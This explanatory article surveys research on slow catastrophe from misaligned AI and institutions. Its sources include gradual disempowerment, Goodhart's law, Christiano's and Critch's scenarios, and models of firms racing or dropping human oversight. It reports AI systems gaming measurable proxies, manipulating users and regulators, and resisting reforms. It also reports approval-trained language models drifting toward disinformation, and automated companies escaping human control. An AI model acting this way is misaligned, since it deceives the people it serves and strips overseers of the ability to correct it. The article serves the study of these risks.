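# Slow economic, institutional and environmental catastrophe from misaligned systems, and how to prevent it

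## What misaligned systems and slow catastrophes are

Economies, governments and other large arrangements of people, rules and machines produce outcomes that nobody chose, though people can usually live with them. A misaligned system is one whose behaviour diverges from what the people it affects want. A slow catastrophe occurs when that divergence grows over years or decades until it does national or global damage. The worry is older than artificial intelligence (AI), but AI adds to it. Even if no machine seizes power, firms and states may use AI to pursue the wrong ends faster, and they may stop needing the human workers, taxpayers and soldiers whose cooperation has so far limited how badly they could treat people.

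The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust, an English hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service, shows the pattern on a small scale. It neglected many of its patients between 2005 and 2009. Channel 4 News' *Mid Staffs inquiry calls for ‘fundamental change’* reported that investigators found people lying in urine-soaked beds while managers concentrated on targets, finances and winning "foundation" status, which gives a trust more independence. Between 2005 and 2008, 400 to 600 more patients died there than statisticians would have expected, though this estimate does not show how many of them better care would have saved. In the press statement of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Inquiry, its chairman, Robert Francis, blamed a system that had "put corporate self interest and cost control ahead of patients and their safety".

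The health service was doing well by the figures that ministers watched. The Independent's *This sickness is about more than individual failings* pointed out that more than 90 per cent of patients now got treatment within 18 weeks, which had seemed impossible in the late 1990s. But the targets were not designed to secure safe or dignified care. Parallel Parliament's *Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust (Inquiry)* (2013) records David Cameron, then prime minister, telling the House of Commons that Francis blamed no specific policy and wanted no scapegoats. The targets alone cannot explain the failure at Mid Staffordshire, since other trusts had the same ones and did not fail as badly. The usual checks were also missing there, as staff considered patient care someone else's problem and the people who should have noticed the warning signs ignored them.

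### Two uses of the word "alignment"

AI researchers usually apply the word "alignment" to a single AI system, which has intent alignment if it tries to do what its user or operator wants. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces human labour and judgement, uses the word more broadly. It defines alignment as the degree to which any system, whether an AI model or a whole economy, satisfies what humans want, leaving aside whether the system is just. By this definition, Mid Staffordshire was a misaligned institution. Its targets were proxy objectives, which are measurable things that managers pursued in place of what patients cared about.

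An AI system can be intent-aligned, meaning that it does what its operators want, and still make matters worse overall. Suppose the managers of such a trust had bought an AI scheduler that did exactly what they asked. The trust would have met its targets more reliably, but its patients might well have been worse off. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that societal systems can drift away from human interests even when every AI system inside them follows its instructions.

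"What humans want" hides a difficulty, because humans want different things. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats misalignment as a case of what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) and gets something other than what it hoped for. LaCroix traces the trouble to three sources:

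- **Objectives.** The agent's formal goal captures the principal's real goal badly.
- **Information.** The principal cannot see or check what the agent does.
- **Principals.** Several parties have a stake, they disagree, and the agent serves some at the expense of others.

Mid Staffordshire had all of these sources of misalignment at once. Removing one leaves the others in place, so LaCroix holds that the useful question is whether a system is aligned "enough, for whom, and at what cost". That is a fair correction to talk of human values as if everyone shared them. It weakens the argument about catastrophe less than one might expect, because landlords and tenants who disagree about rents still both want enough to eat.

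### Why markets and states have served people tolerably well

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which people keep societal systems roughly aligned with human interests. Explicit steering is deliberate, as when people vote, strike, boycott companies, buy products that fit their principles or turn down jobs in industries they dislike. Implicit steering requires no intention. Economies and states cannot run without human work and cooperation, so to thrive, a firm or government has to keep many people alive, trained and reasonably willing to cooperate.

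Their example is a cup of coffee, which a customer in a rich country can reliably buy because farmers, agronomists, hauliers and baristas, most of them working for their own ends, keep up a long chain of production. The chain serves customers who have money, and they have it mainly because someone finds their own work worth paying for. The same loop runs through the whole economy, with people as both buyers and workers in most transactions. Consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP), and the labour share, the part of national income paid for human work, has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century.

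States depend on people in a similar way. They need citizens who pay taxes and fight in the army, as Jan Kulveit puts it in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. They also need clerks, judges and police officers, any of whom may stall or refuse an order. Even a totalitarian government has to staff its security services with people and worry about what they will put up with.

Kulveit and colleagues concede that the effect of implicit steering is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a society without it. For the same reason, nobody has tested it properly, and the record is mixed. Slave economies depended on human labour as heavily as any economy ever has, but this did not make slaveholders kind. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have revoked rights and committed genocide while relying on people throughout. They make the weaker and more defensible claim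 that a system that needs people eventually breaks down if it fails to meet their basic needs. Dependence on people therefore limits how bad things can get, but still allows severe harm.

AI could remove that floor and also weaken explicit steering. Workers can't put pressure on an employer by striking if machines can run the plant, and shoppers without wages have little to spend on principled purchases. Votes would keep their legal force for longer, but a government that gets its revenue and security from machines has less to fear from voters.

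### Which outcomes count as catastrophes

The standard vocabulary for very large harms comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity. An endurable harm is one that people can recover from or learn to cope with. A terminal harm kills its victims or permanently cripples their prospects. An existential risk is both global and terminal. It would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In Bostrom's scheme, major worldwide recessions, moderate global warming and threats to biodiversity are endurable.

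Bostrom's later restatement, in *Existential Risk*, refers to destroying the potential for *desirable* future development. The addition of "desirable" matters for slow outcomes because an economy could grow forever and still count as an existential catastrophe if the growth did nothing that anyone would want.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that the category excludes mass suffering on a planetary scale so long as humanity survives it. Bostrom did write that endurable is not the same as acceptable, but the objection is reasonable and is a good reason to keep a second, broader term, "catastrophe", for harm to lives, livelihoods or self-government across a whole country or more, whether or not people later recover. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for developing very capable AI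 safely, uses a similar term, "severe harm", for incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. Both terms have vague boundaries.

By these definitions, the events at Mid Staffordshire were terrible but not a catastrophe. Ten years of mass unemployment that a later government reversed would be an endurable catastrophe. Absolute disempowerment, in which people lose even the means to meet basic needs, would be existential if it were worldwide and permanent.

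Relative disempowerment, in which people stay materially well off but lose their influence over what happens, is the contested case. Kulveit and colleagues regard it as an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fall, which would make a permanent version existential. Someone who judges a society by health and income would call the same outcome a success. Measurement can't settle this dispute because it is about what is worth having. Whether people could still reverse the loss at a given stage, however, is a factual question, and much of the case for calling slow outcomes existential depends on the answer.

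In a sudden takeover, AI systems seize decisive power over humanity in a short time, perhaps after concealing their aims. A slow catastrophe requires neither concealment nor a leap in capability. It could result from companies, ministries and consumers each following their own incentives, without any AI ending up in charge. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and point out that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction between decisive risk, which comes from one abrupt event, and accumulative risk, which comes from many smaller harms that weaken society until a shock breaks it.

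### Where the idea comes from

Bostrom's 2002 paper already distinguished "bangs", or sudden disasters, from "whimpers", in which an advanced successor to present-day civilisation evolves gradually and irrevocably until the things people value have almost disappeared. The main candidate for a cause was competition, because future beings that devoted everything to spreading themselves would crowd out those that devoted something to other pursuits. Bostrom thought this might take a very long time but still mattered now, because the process could prove impossible to stop once it began. The paper also described "crunches", in which humanity survives but can never develop further, for instance because it has used up the easily mined fuels and ores and then loses its technology in some other disaster. Bostrom rated crunches much less likely than bangs.

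The blogger Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) illustrates the competitive mechanism with multipolar traps, in which several parties compete for one thing and each can get ahead by giving up something else it values. Those who make the sacrifice prosper and the rest must copy them or go under, until everyone is back in the same relative position but has lost the thing they gave up. One example anticipates the later argument about implicit steering. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia cannot let quality slip too far or Americans will stop buying, and it cannot treat its pickers too badly or they will leave. Once a robot can pick the coffee, the pressure to treat pickers decently is gone. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, on the blog Nintil, replied that the essay assumes wholly selfish actors, and that niceness has a chance to win if actors are even slightly less selfish, say 95 per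 cent. This reply is persuasive where a few decent actors can set an example or a rule, but less so where competition drives them out of business first.

Alexander went further in Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), which starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor hopes to improve the world, the workers support families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a parent uses the car to drive a child to football practice. Alexander then replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a business-running program. An automated fund owns the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials for other such companies. Each replacement makes business sense, but by the end hardly any human purpose remains. In the simplest version, just two companies trade with each other indefinitely, one turning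 steel into mining robots and the other using the robots to produce steel.

The essay also includes the best objection to its own scenario. The earliest companies must sell to people, the next ones to companies that sell to people, and so on, so a closed loop could form only by accident. People would also remain the ultimate shareholders. Alexander replied that in an economy with a hundred layers between a mine and a human customer, each layer might serve the next slightly wrongly and the errors could add up, though he did not claim to know how far. He did not expect this future, because he thought superintelligent AI was more likely to emerge abruptly from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

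### Accident, misuse and structure

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote *Thinking About Risks From AI*, analysts sorted AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, and misuse, where somebody uses it unethically. Both categories direct attention to the last link in the causal chain, the faulty machine or the bad actor. For use in policy, Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third category, structural risk, which arises from the incentives and surroundings in which everyone acts. A risk is structural if it would stay about the same even if one person or system behaved better. With an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

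Technology and structure influence each other. On one reading of the First World War, which historians still debate, Europe's railways worked as intended, but their interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped turn a crisis into a general war. Structural pressure on the people who build a technology can also cause what looks like a simple accident. Investigators found that the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to stop, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of closing the unit.

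Shah and colleagues, who include Dafoe, now use four categories. They keep misuse and split accidents into misalignment, where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and mistakes, where it does not know that harm will follow. The fourth category, structural risks, covers harms that no change to one person's behaviour, or to one system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented. The categories overlap, as the Uber case shows. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan because each tends to need its own remedy and many call for new norms or institutions, which a developer can hardly supply. They add that better alignment techniques would at least be useful to regulators. Most slow catastrophes therefore fall outside the main technical programme of a leading laboratory, including two scenarios that shaped the subject. Paul Christiano describes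 a society that gets ever better at pursuing what it can measure. Andrew Critch's "production web" consists of automated companies that trade mainly with each other and come to need no human input.

### Economic, institutional and environmental damage

Economic damage means that people lose income, purchasing power or access to necessities. It can happen even when economic statistics look good. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy whose output grows rapidly while AI-run businesses bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until ordinary people cannot afford them.

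Institutional damage means that the public loses the power to direct or correct the institutions that act on its behalf. Elections and courts continue, but decisions come from processes that citizens, and eventually politicians, cannot understand or change.

Environmental damage reaches people largely through externalities, the costs of an activity that fall on people who are not party to it. Alexander's coffee plantation, for example, may stand on the habitat of a rare bird. Its customers still get their coffee and its pickers their wages, so the loss of the bird doesn't affect the business. Implicit steering has always been weakest at preventing this kind of harm, even when people did every job.

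One kind of damage can lead to another, and so can attempts to repair it. A company that profits from pollution can spend some of the profit on lobbying against pollution rules. A government that replaces lost wages with public payments relieves the economic harm, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it also gains power over citizens whose taxes it no longer needs.

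## Pursuing what can be measured

A hospital can easily count the patients it treats within 18 weeks, but not the patients it treats with dignity. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, based a scenario of slow catastrophe on this kind of difference. Part I of his essay *What failure looks like* (2019) argues that machine learning will make people far better at getting what they can measure without making them equally good at getting what they want. The scenario assumes that nobody has fully solved intent alignment, so developers can build AI systems that raise a number, but not systems that reliably pursue a goal that no number measures well.

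### How easy measures could win

Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and use it to find what would persuade him. Such methods suit any goal whose success can be measured quickly. They are little use for helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly measure whether that help succeeded. The helper has to understand why one piece of advice is better than another. Christiano draws similar contrasts between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising people's reported satisfaction and helping them live well.

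Easily measured goals already have an advantage over goals that are hard to measure, and machine learning increases it. A program that learns by trial and error against a score can test far more strategies than any campaign manager. People will try to use this ability by giving AI systems proxies for what they care about, and for a while the proxies will serve them. Later, pursuing the proxies will no longer achieve the real goals. Companies will come to profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces that pursue fewer complaints and a stronger public sense of security will hide their failures and suppress complaints. Investors will try to change the world with their profits, and their advisers will manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

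None of this would be catastrophic if people kept correcting the proxies, and Christiano expects them to do so at first. They notice abuses, improve the measures and ban the worst tactics. But as the economy grows more complex, that job becomes too hard for people to do unaided. They hand it to AI systems, which also learn by trial and error and need something measurable to aim at. A regulator's AI might learn to maximise the number of abuses it appears to have stopped. Eventually, any large reform would lower the scores of millions of systems, which therefore oppose it.

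There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really do get richer for a time, and well-informed observers can reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' purposes are worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Human intentions end up as one weak influence among many, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper". In the comments under the essay, he conceded that the period it describes could be brief.

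Two steps in this argument need support. One is that pursuing a proxy very hard does harm, rather than just achieving less than people hoped. The other is that people fail to correct it in time.

### Goodhart's law

The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once policymakers start using it for control. People now use the name for several different failures, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four.

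Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a score equals true quality plus random error, the highest scorers have probably been lucky as well as good. If quality and error follow bell curves with equal spread, a candidate who scores 20 points above average is, on average, only 10 points better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of intelligent agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. This effect occurs with every inexact measure, but a selector can allow for it by expecting less of the top scorers, and choosing them is still better than choosing at random.

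Extremal Goodhart occurs when pursuing a measure leads to unfamiliar conditions where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Wind speed, for example, follows one relationship with height near the ground and another above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Someone who learned the rule near the ground and kept building higher would eventually find that it no longer worked. *Embedded Agency* explains that this variant is harder to anticipate than noise because the change can be sharp and come with little or no warning.

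Causal Goodhart occurs when somebody acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link to the goal. For example, a teacher can alter pupils' marks without teaching them anything. Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some residents bred cobras to collect it. The closely related Campbell's law holds that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

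Pursuing a measure too hard can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law and prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps arise between the measure and the goal. When such gaps are extremely rare, top scores mostly reflect real quality, but when they are less rare, a search through enough options will mostly select ones whose scores are badly wrong. A more capable AI system searches more options, so a measure that is safe for a weak system to pursue may be dangerous for a stronger one.

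### What happens to things the proxy leaves out

Suppose a community values manufactured goods, *g*, and clean water, *w*, and its welfare is ln *g* + ln *w*. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra unit worth less than the one before and makes running out of either disastrous. Resources are limited, so *g* + *w* = 10. The community starts with 2 units of goods and 8 of water, and hands production to a system that maximises goods alone.

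| Goods | Clean water | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.04 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

At first the system does what people hoped, because goods are scarce and water is plentiful. Welfare peaks at 5 units of each and then declines, but it does not fall below its starting level until goods pass 8, when the system has completed three-quarters of its possible expansion. Welfare falls by about 1.0 as goods go from 5 to 9 units, and by another 2.2 as they go from 9 to 9.9. Output rises throughout, so anyone who watches only output sees steady success. Even if pursuing a proxy has helped people for a long time, that is poor evidence that pursuing it further is safe.

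In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this. In their model, people care about *L* features of the world, and a robot maximises a proxy that depends on only *J* of them (*J* < *L*). Welfare rises with every feature, and the proxy rises with every feature it includes, but increasing any feature uses up limited resources. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

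The lowest possible value might still be tolerable, so their main theorem adds a condition. For any level of welfare, however low, maximising the proxy eventually pushes welfare below that level if an omitted feature can fall far enough, whichever features the designers chose to include and whatever method the robot uses. This is guaranteed exactly when, for every level of welfare, the set of feasible states at least that good is "compact". Roughly, this means that nobody can keep changing the world in any one direction without either running out of resources or making people worse off than that level.

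Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only the first two into the proxy because the others are harder to measure. In their simulation, total value rises, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same thing happens when the proxy contains any other pair of these features.

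The theorem is sound, but its conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes unavoidable trade-offs, whereas a wasteful economy can often have more goods and cleaner water at once. Many things that people value also rise and fall together under conditions that are easy to reach, so a modest improvement in one tends to improve others. A more capable system can find ways to improve one without the others. On this view, a proxy can be imperfect, but people can tolerate less error as AI improves, and safety depends on whether their descriptions of what they want improve faster than AI does.

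The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem predicts harm only if the omitted features can fall low enough. If something kept the community's water from dropping below 3 units, the system would have to stop at 7 units of goods, and welfare would be 3.04, higher than at the start. Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any measure of welfare with a lowest possible value, although proxies can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad life can get. The theorem also describes where the process ends but not how long it takes, so it cannot be used to judge whether the decline is near.

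Listing everything that people value would not remove the danger. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include every valued feature but weigh them wrongly. In its example, an AI agent runs a restaurant, and its objective includes both meals served and customer satisfaction, yet it may still sacrifice satisfaction completely. In the water example, a system that gave goods nine times the weight of water would settle at 9 units of goods and 1 of water, which leaves people worse off than at the start. Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist wherever some efficient trade-off is very bad for people, but they do not prove that training is likely to produce one.

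### Training language models to win approval

Christiano's scenario implies that systems trained to win people over will learn to mislead them, even if nobody asks for that. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each task, El and Zou used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

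During training, the model wrote two versions of each message. Twenty simulated readers, each a copy of the language model GPT-4o-mini with a different personal background, commented on both and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most readers preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. Afterwards they had the trained models compete against the untrained ones and used a stronger model, GPT-4o, to check the messages for harmful content.

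Text feedback worked better on average. With it, Qwen won 57.5 per cent of its social media contests against its untrained version, while Llama won 55.9 per cent of its sales contests and 54.9 per cent of its elections. Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour. The table gives the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training with text feedback.

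| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

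Some of the falsehoods were small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description named no such material, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Most of the harmful behaviours were also rare, so small increases look large in relative terms. Qwen's 40 per cent rise in misrepresentation amounts to about four more misleading pitches in a thousand. Its disinformation on social media nearly tripled, from roughly 17 posts in 1,024 to 49, but Llama's fell by more than a quarter. The paper's abstract reports a 4.9 per cent gain in votes alongside 22.3 per cent more disinformation, but in the detailed results those two figures come from different models.

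El and Zou checked in two ways whether the results depend on the simulated readers. They showed people pairs of sales texts, and the people preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), so the gain in persuasiveness carried over to humans. They also repeated the experiment with simulated readers defined by age, income and similar traits instead of life stories. On average, misrepresentation and populism rose again, by 18 and 19 per cent, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6 per cent.

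The experiment is decent evidence that rewarding approval can teach a model to deceive as a side effect, though the effect is modest and uneven. It is weaker evidence about real markets, where customers return faulty goods and journalists check figures. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications. They also encountered one existing safeguard when OpenAI's training service rejected their election material, but they found no comparable restriction on training models for sales or social media engagement.

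### Whether people would correct the measures

The main objection to Christiano's scenario is that people have usually noticed when a new technique stopped serving them. In the late 1940s George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to find the best solution to a large class of problems with constraints. He later used it to plan his own diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar, and when he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he gave up on the method and ate sensibly. The wider history of computing has been similar. People tried the new methods on all kinds of problems, found out where they failed and mostly stopped using them there, and they went on valuing love and justice even though no computer could calculate them.

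Dantzig had two advantages that people in Christiano's scenario would lack. The mistake was obviously absurd, and the computer only gave advice, which he could ignore. An AI system that runs a police force acts before anyone reviews each decision, and its mistakes may look like a drop in crime. In Christiano's scenario, AI also does most of the work in the economy, which has no close historical precedent.

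CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and police activity, is a closer comparison, since its figures affect officers' promotions and pay. According to *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020), it made cities much safer at first, but officers later under-reported crimes and stopped people because they matched the race and age of known offenders. In one year New York's reported crime fell by 80 per cent, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 per cent. Clarke takes these details from a podcast, so the figures are rough. People did discover the manipulation, which partly supports the objection, but they did so because officers could see it and talk about it.

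Clarke doubts that people could catch AI systems so easily, since today's machine learning models are hard to interpret. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind Google DeepMind's safety plan, replied that these models are easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing individual workers with AI would not necessarily make an institution more opaque, though replacing the whole institution with one system might. Both points seem right, so how organisations adopt AI matters as much as the models themselves.

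Clarke describes several reasons people may fail to fix the problem even if they see it. Anyone who abandons a profitable proxy while competitors keep using it loses ground to them, and those who benefit from the proxy lobby against reform. When the figures look good, people find it hard to agree that anything is wrong. Over time people also lose the skills they would need to manage without the AI systems, and the systems may resist changes that would lower their scores. Shah considers lost skills and resistance from the systems the most likely causes of a permanent loss of control.

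Clarke's main historical parallel is New Zealand, where the Māori were the only inhabitants in 1769. Each tribe gained by selling land to the British for guns and tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in wars with those that had them. But together the tribes sold so much land so cheaply that by 1872 the British had substantial control over the country's future. The parallel shows how people can lose control through a series of trades that each looked worthwhile. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a society chooses a bad measure for its own machines, because the British were a rival people with their own plans from the start.

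Sceptics also asked in 2019 why there was no clear sign of the problem when machine learning was already widely used. Defenders replied that AI still played only a small part in the economy, and they pointed to social media. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that programs built to maximise clicks learned to make users' political views more extreme, because extreme users are more predictable. That claim is contested, and Clarke presents it as Russell's. Another question was why measurement deserved special attention when machine learning also struggled with scarce data and with cause and effect. The best answer is that more capable systems will probably overcome those weaknesses, but won't necessarily learn which goal people meant.

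AI could also help make corrections. Carl Shulman, a researcher who debated the essay with Christiano, expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it immediately to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as click-driven manipulation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give this hope some mathematical support by proving that people can keep gaining if they regularly revise the proxy, as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for them to keep up. In the water example, the community would only have to stop the system at 5 units of each, but to do so it must know how much water is left and still be able to give the order.

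Clarke is unsure whether faster change would make correction more or less likely. People tend to ignore harm that builds up slowly, but if harm arrives very quickly, the first clear warning may come too late to act on.

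## Competition that pushes human control aside

Competition is one of several reasons people in Christiano's scenario fail to correct a bad measure. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) presents competition as the main cause of catastrophe. In a multipolar world, several powerful parties use AI and none of them controls the rest.

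### Processes that do not depend on who takes part

Critch's term "robust agent-agnostic process" means a process that keeps going whichever agents carry out its steps. A group walking to a restaurant is an example. The walk is robust because if one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because anyone can take the front and choose the way, and the group still arrives. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk the friend into leaving the group.

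Critch thinks that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company may not stop some routes to catastrophe, and might be harder than changing the conditions under which all companies operate. Processes that don't depend on particular companies can also be useful. Critch welcomes a proposal for market-like competition to find regulatory solutions to AI risks, which could go on protecting people whichever firms took part.

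### The production web

In the scenario, several technology companies sell management software that analyses a firm's cash flows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff and settle conflicts between colleagues with almost no help. Firms in nearly every industry adopt it, and firms without it fall behind.

The most automated firms negotiate and close deals fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. Companies in materials, property, construction and utilities team up with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, until the group, called the production web, needs nothing from other firms. One member then develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

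People have little reason to object at this stage, since the companies in the web sell them plenty of goods at very low prices. Each company roughly maximises production in its industry, but its actual objective is encoded in a huge set of numbers, tuned in training for business success, that nobody can interpret. Because banks run by humans are too slow for them, the companies switch to digital currencies, leaving regulators without a paper trail. Courts are little help because competition law is mainly about whether consumers benefit, and they do. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.

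Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to appease anyone, and they use up resources that people need but machines don't.

In one of Critch's other versions of the story, software replaces engineers first and managers later. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how society will benefit. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or lose influence. Governments that want to shut down the web would have to fight a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. In a fast version, automated organisations that broker deals in a digital currency are doing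 business with almost every major company within 150 days.

The versions differ in the order of events, the role of the banks and the speed. In all of them, competitive pressure increases automation and reduces human control. Critch describes this pressure as a control loop, which brings a system back on course after a disturbance, as a thermostat does with room temperature. A firm or country that keeps a slow human step loses business to those that have removed it. It then removes the step too, or it shrinks, and either way a larger share of the economy runs without that step. A chief executive who refuses to automate on principle affects which firms grow, but the economy still moves in the same direction.

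One reader of the post objected that the stories assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against firms that automate everything. This criticism is fair and suggests that the loop would work more slowly than the stories imply. It would stop altogether only if inefficient firms stayed protected from competition indefinitely.

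### A game between two firms

Suppose two firms use AI to run their operations, and each decides whether to keep human overseers who can check and halt the AI. The table gives their profits in arbitrary units, with Firm A's first.

| | Firm B keeps oversight | Firm B drops oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps oversight** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **Firm A drops oversight** | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B keeps oversight, A earns 7 by dropping it and only 5 by keeping it. If B drops oversight, A earns 3 by dropping it too and only 1 by keeping it. So A does better by dropping oversight whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both drop it and earn 3 each, although they would have earned 5 each if both had kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When both firms drop oversight, outsiders also suffer from mistakes that an overseer would have caught. The table leaves out that harm because it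 doesn't affect either firm's profits, and so it doesn't affect their choices.

Neither firm needs bad motives or a disobedient AI to drop oversight. An intent-aligned AI adviser, asked only to maximise A's profit, would correctly recommend doing so. A levy or an enforceable agreement could change that recommendation.

Repeated competition could also lead firms to keep human oversight. Suppose two firms choose every year, each can see what the other did, and each promises to keep oversight until the other drops it. A firm that breaks the promise earns 7 instead of 5 in the first year, but 3 instead of 5 in every later year because the other firm drops oversight too. Breaking the promise doesn't pay if the firm values next year's profit at more than half of this year's. Most firms care about the future at least that much, so two firms that can watch each other may well keep oversight. This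 is harder when there are many firms, when they can't see inside each other's operations, or when a single lead could settle the contest for good.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a winner-takes-all race among *n* teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

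A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the cut also makes disaster more likely if the team wins. Since it wins with probability 1/*n*, the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least *en*, they choose complete safety.

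The paper also solves the cases where teams know their own capability or everyone's. Its formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely in every column. More surprisingly, knowing something about the teams' capabilities also makes it more likely. A team that learns it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has to take risks to stay ahead. The danger falls as *μ* rises, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

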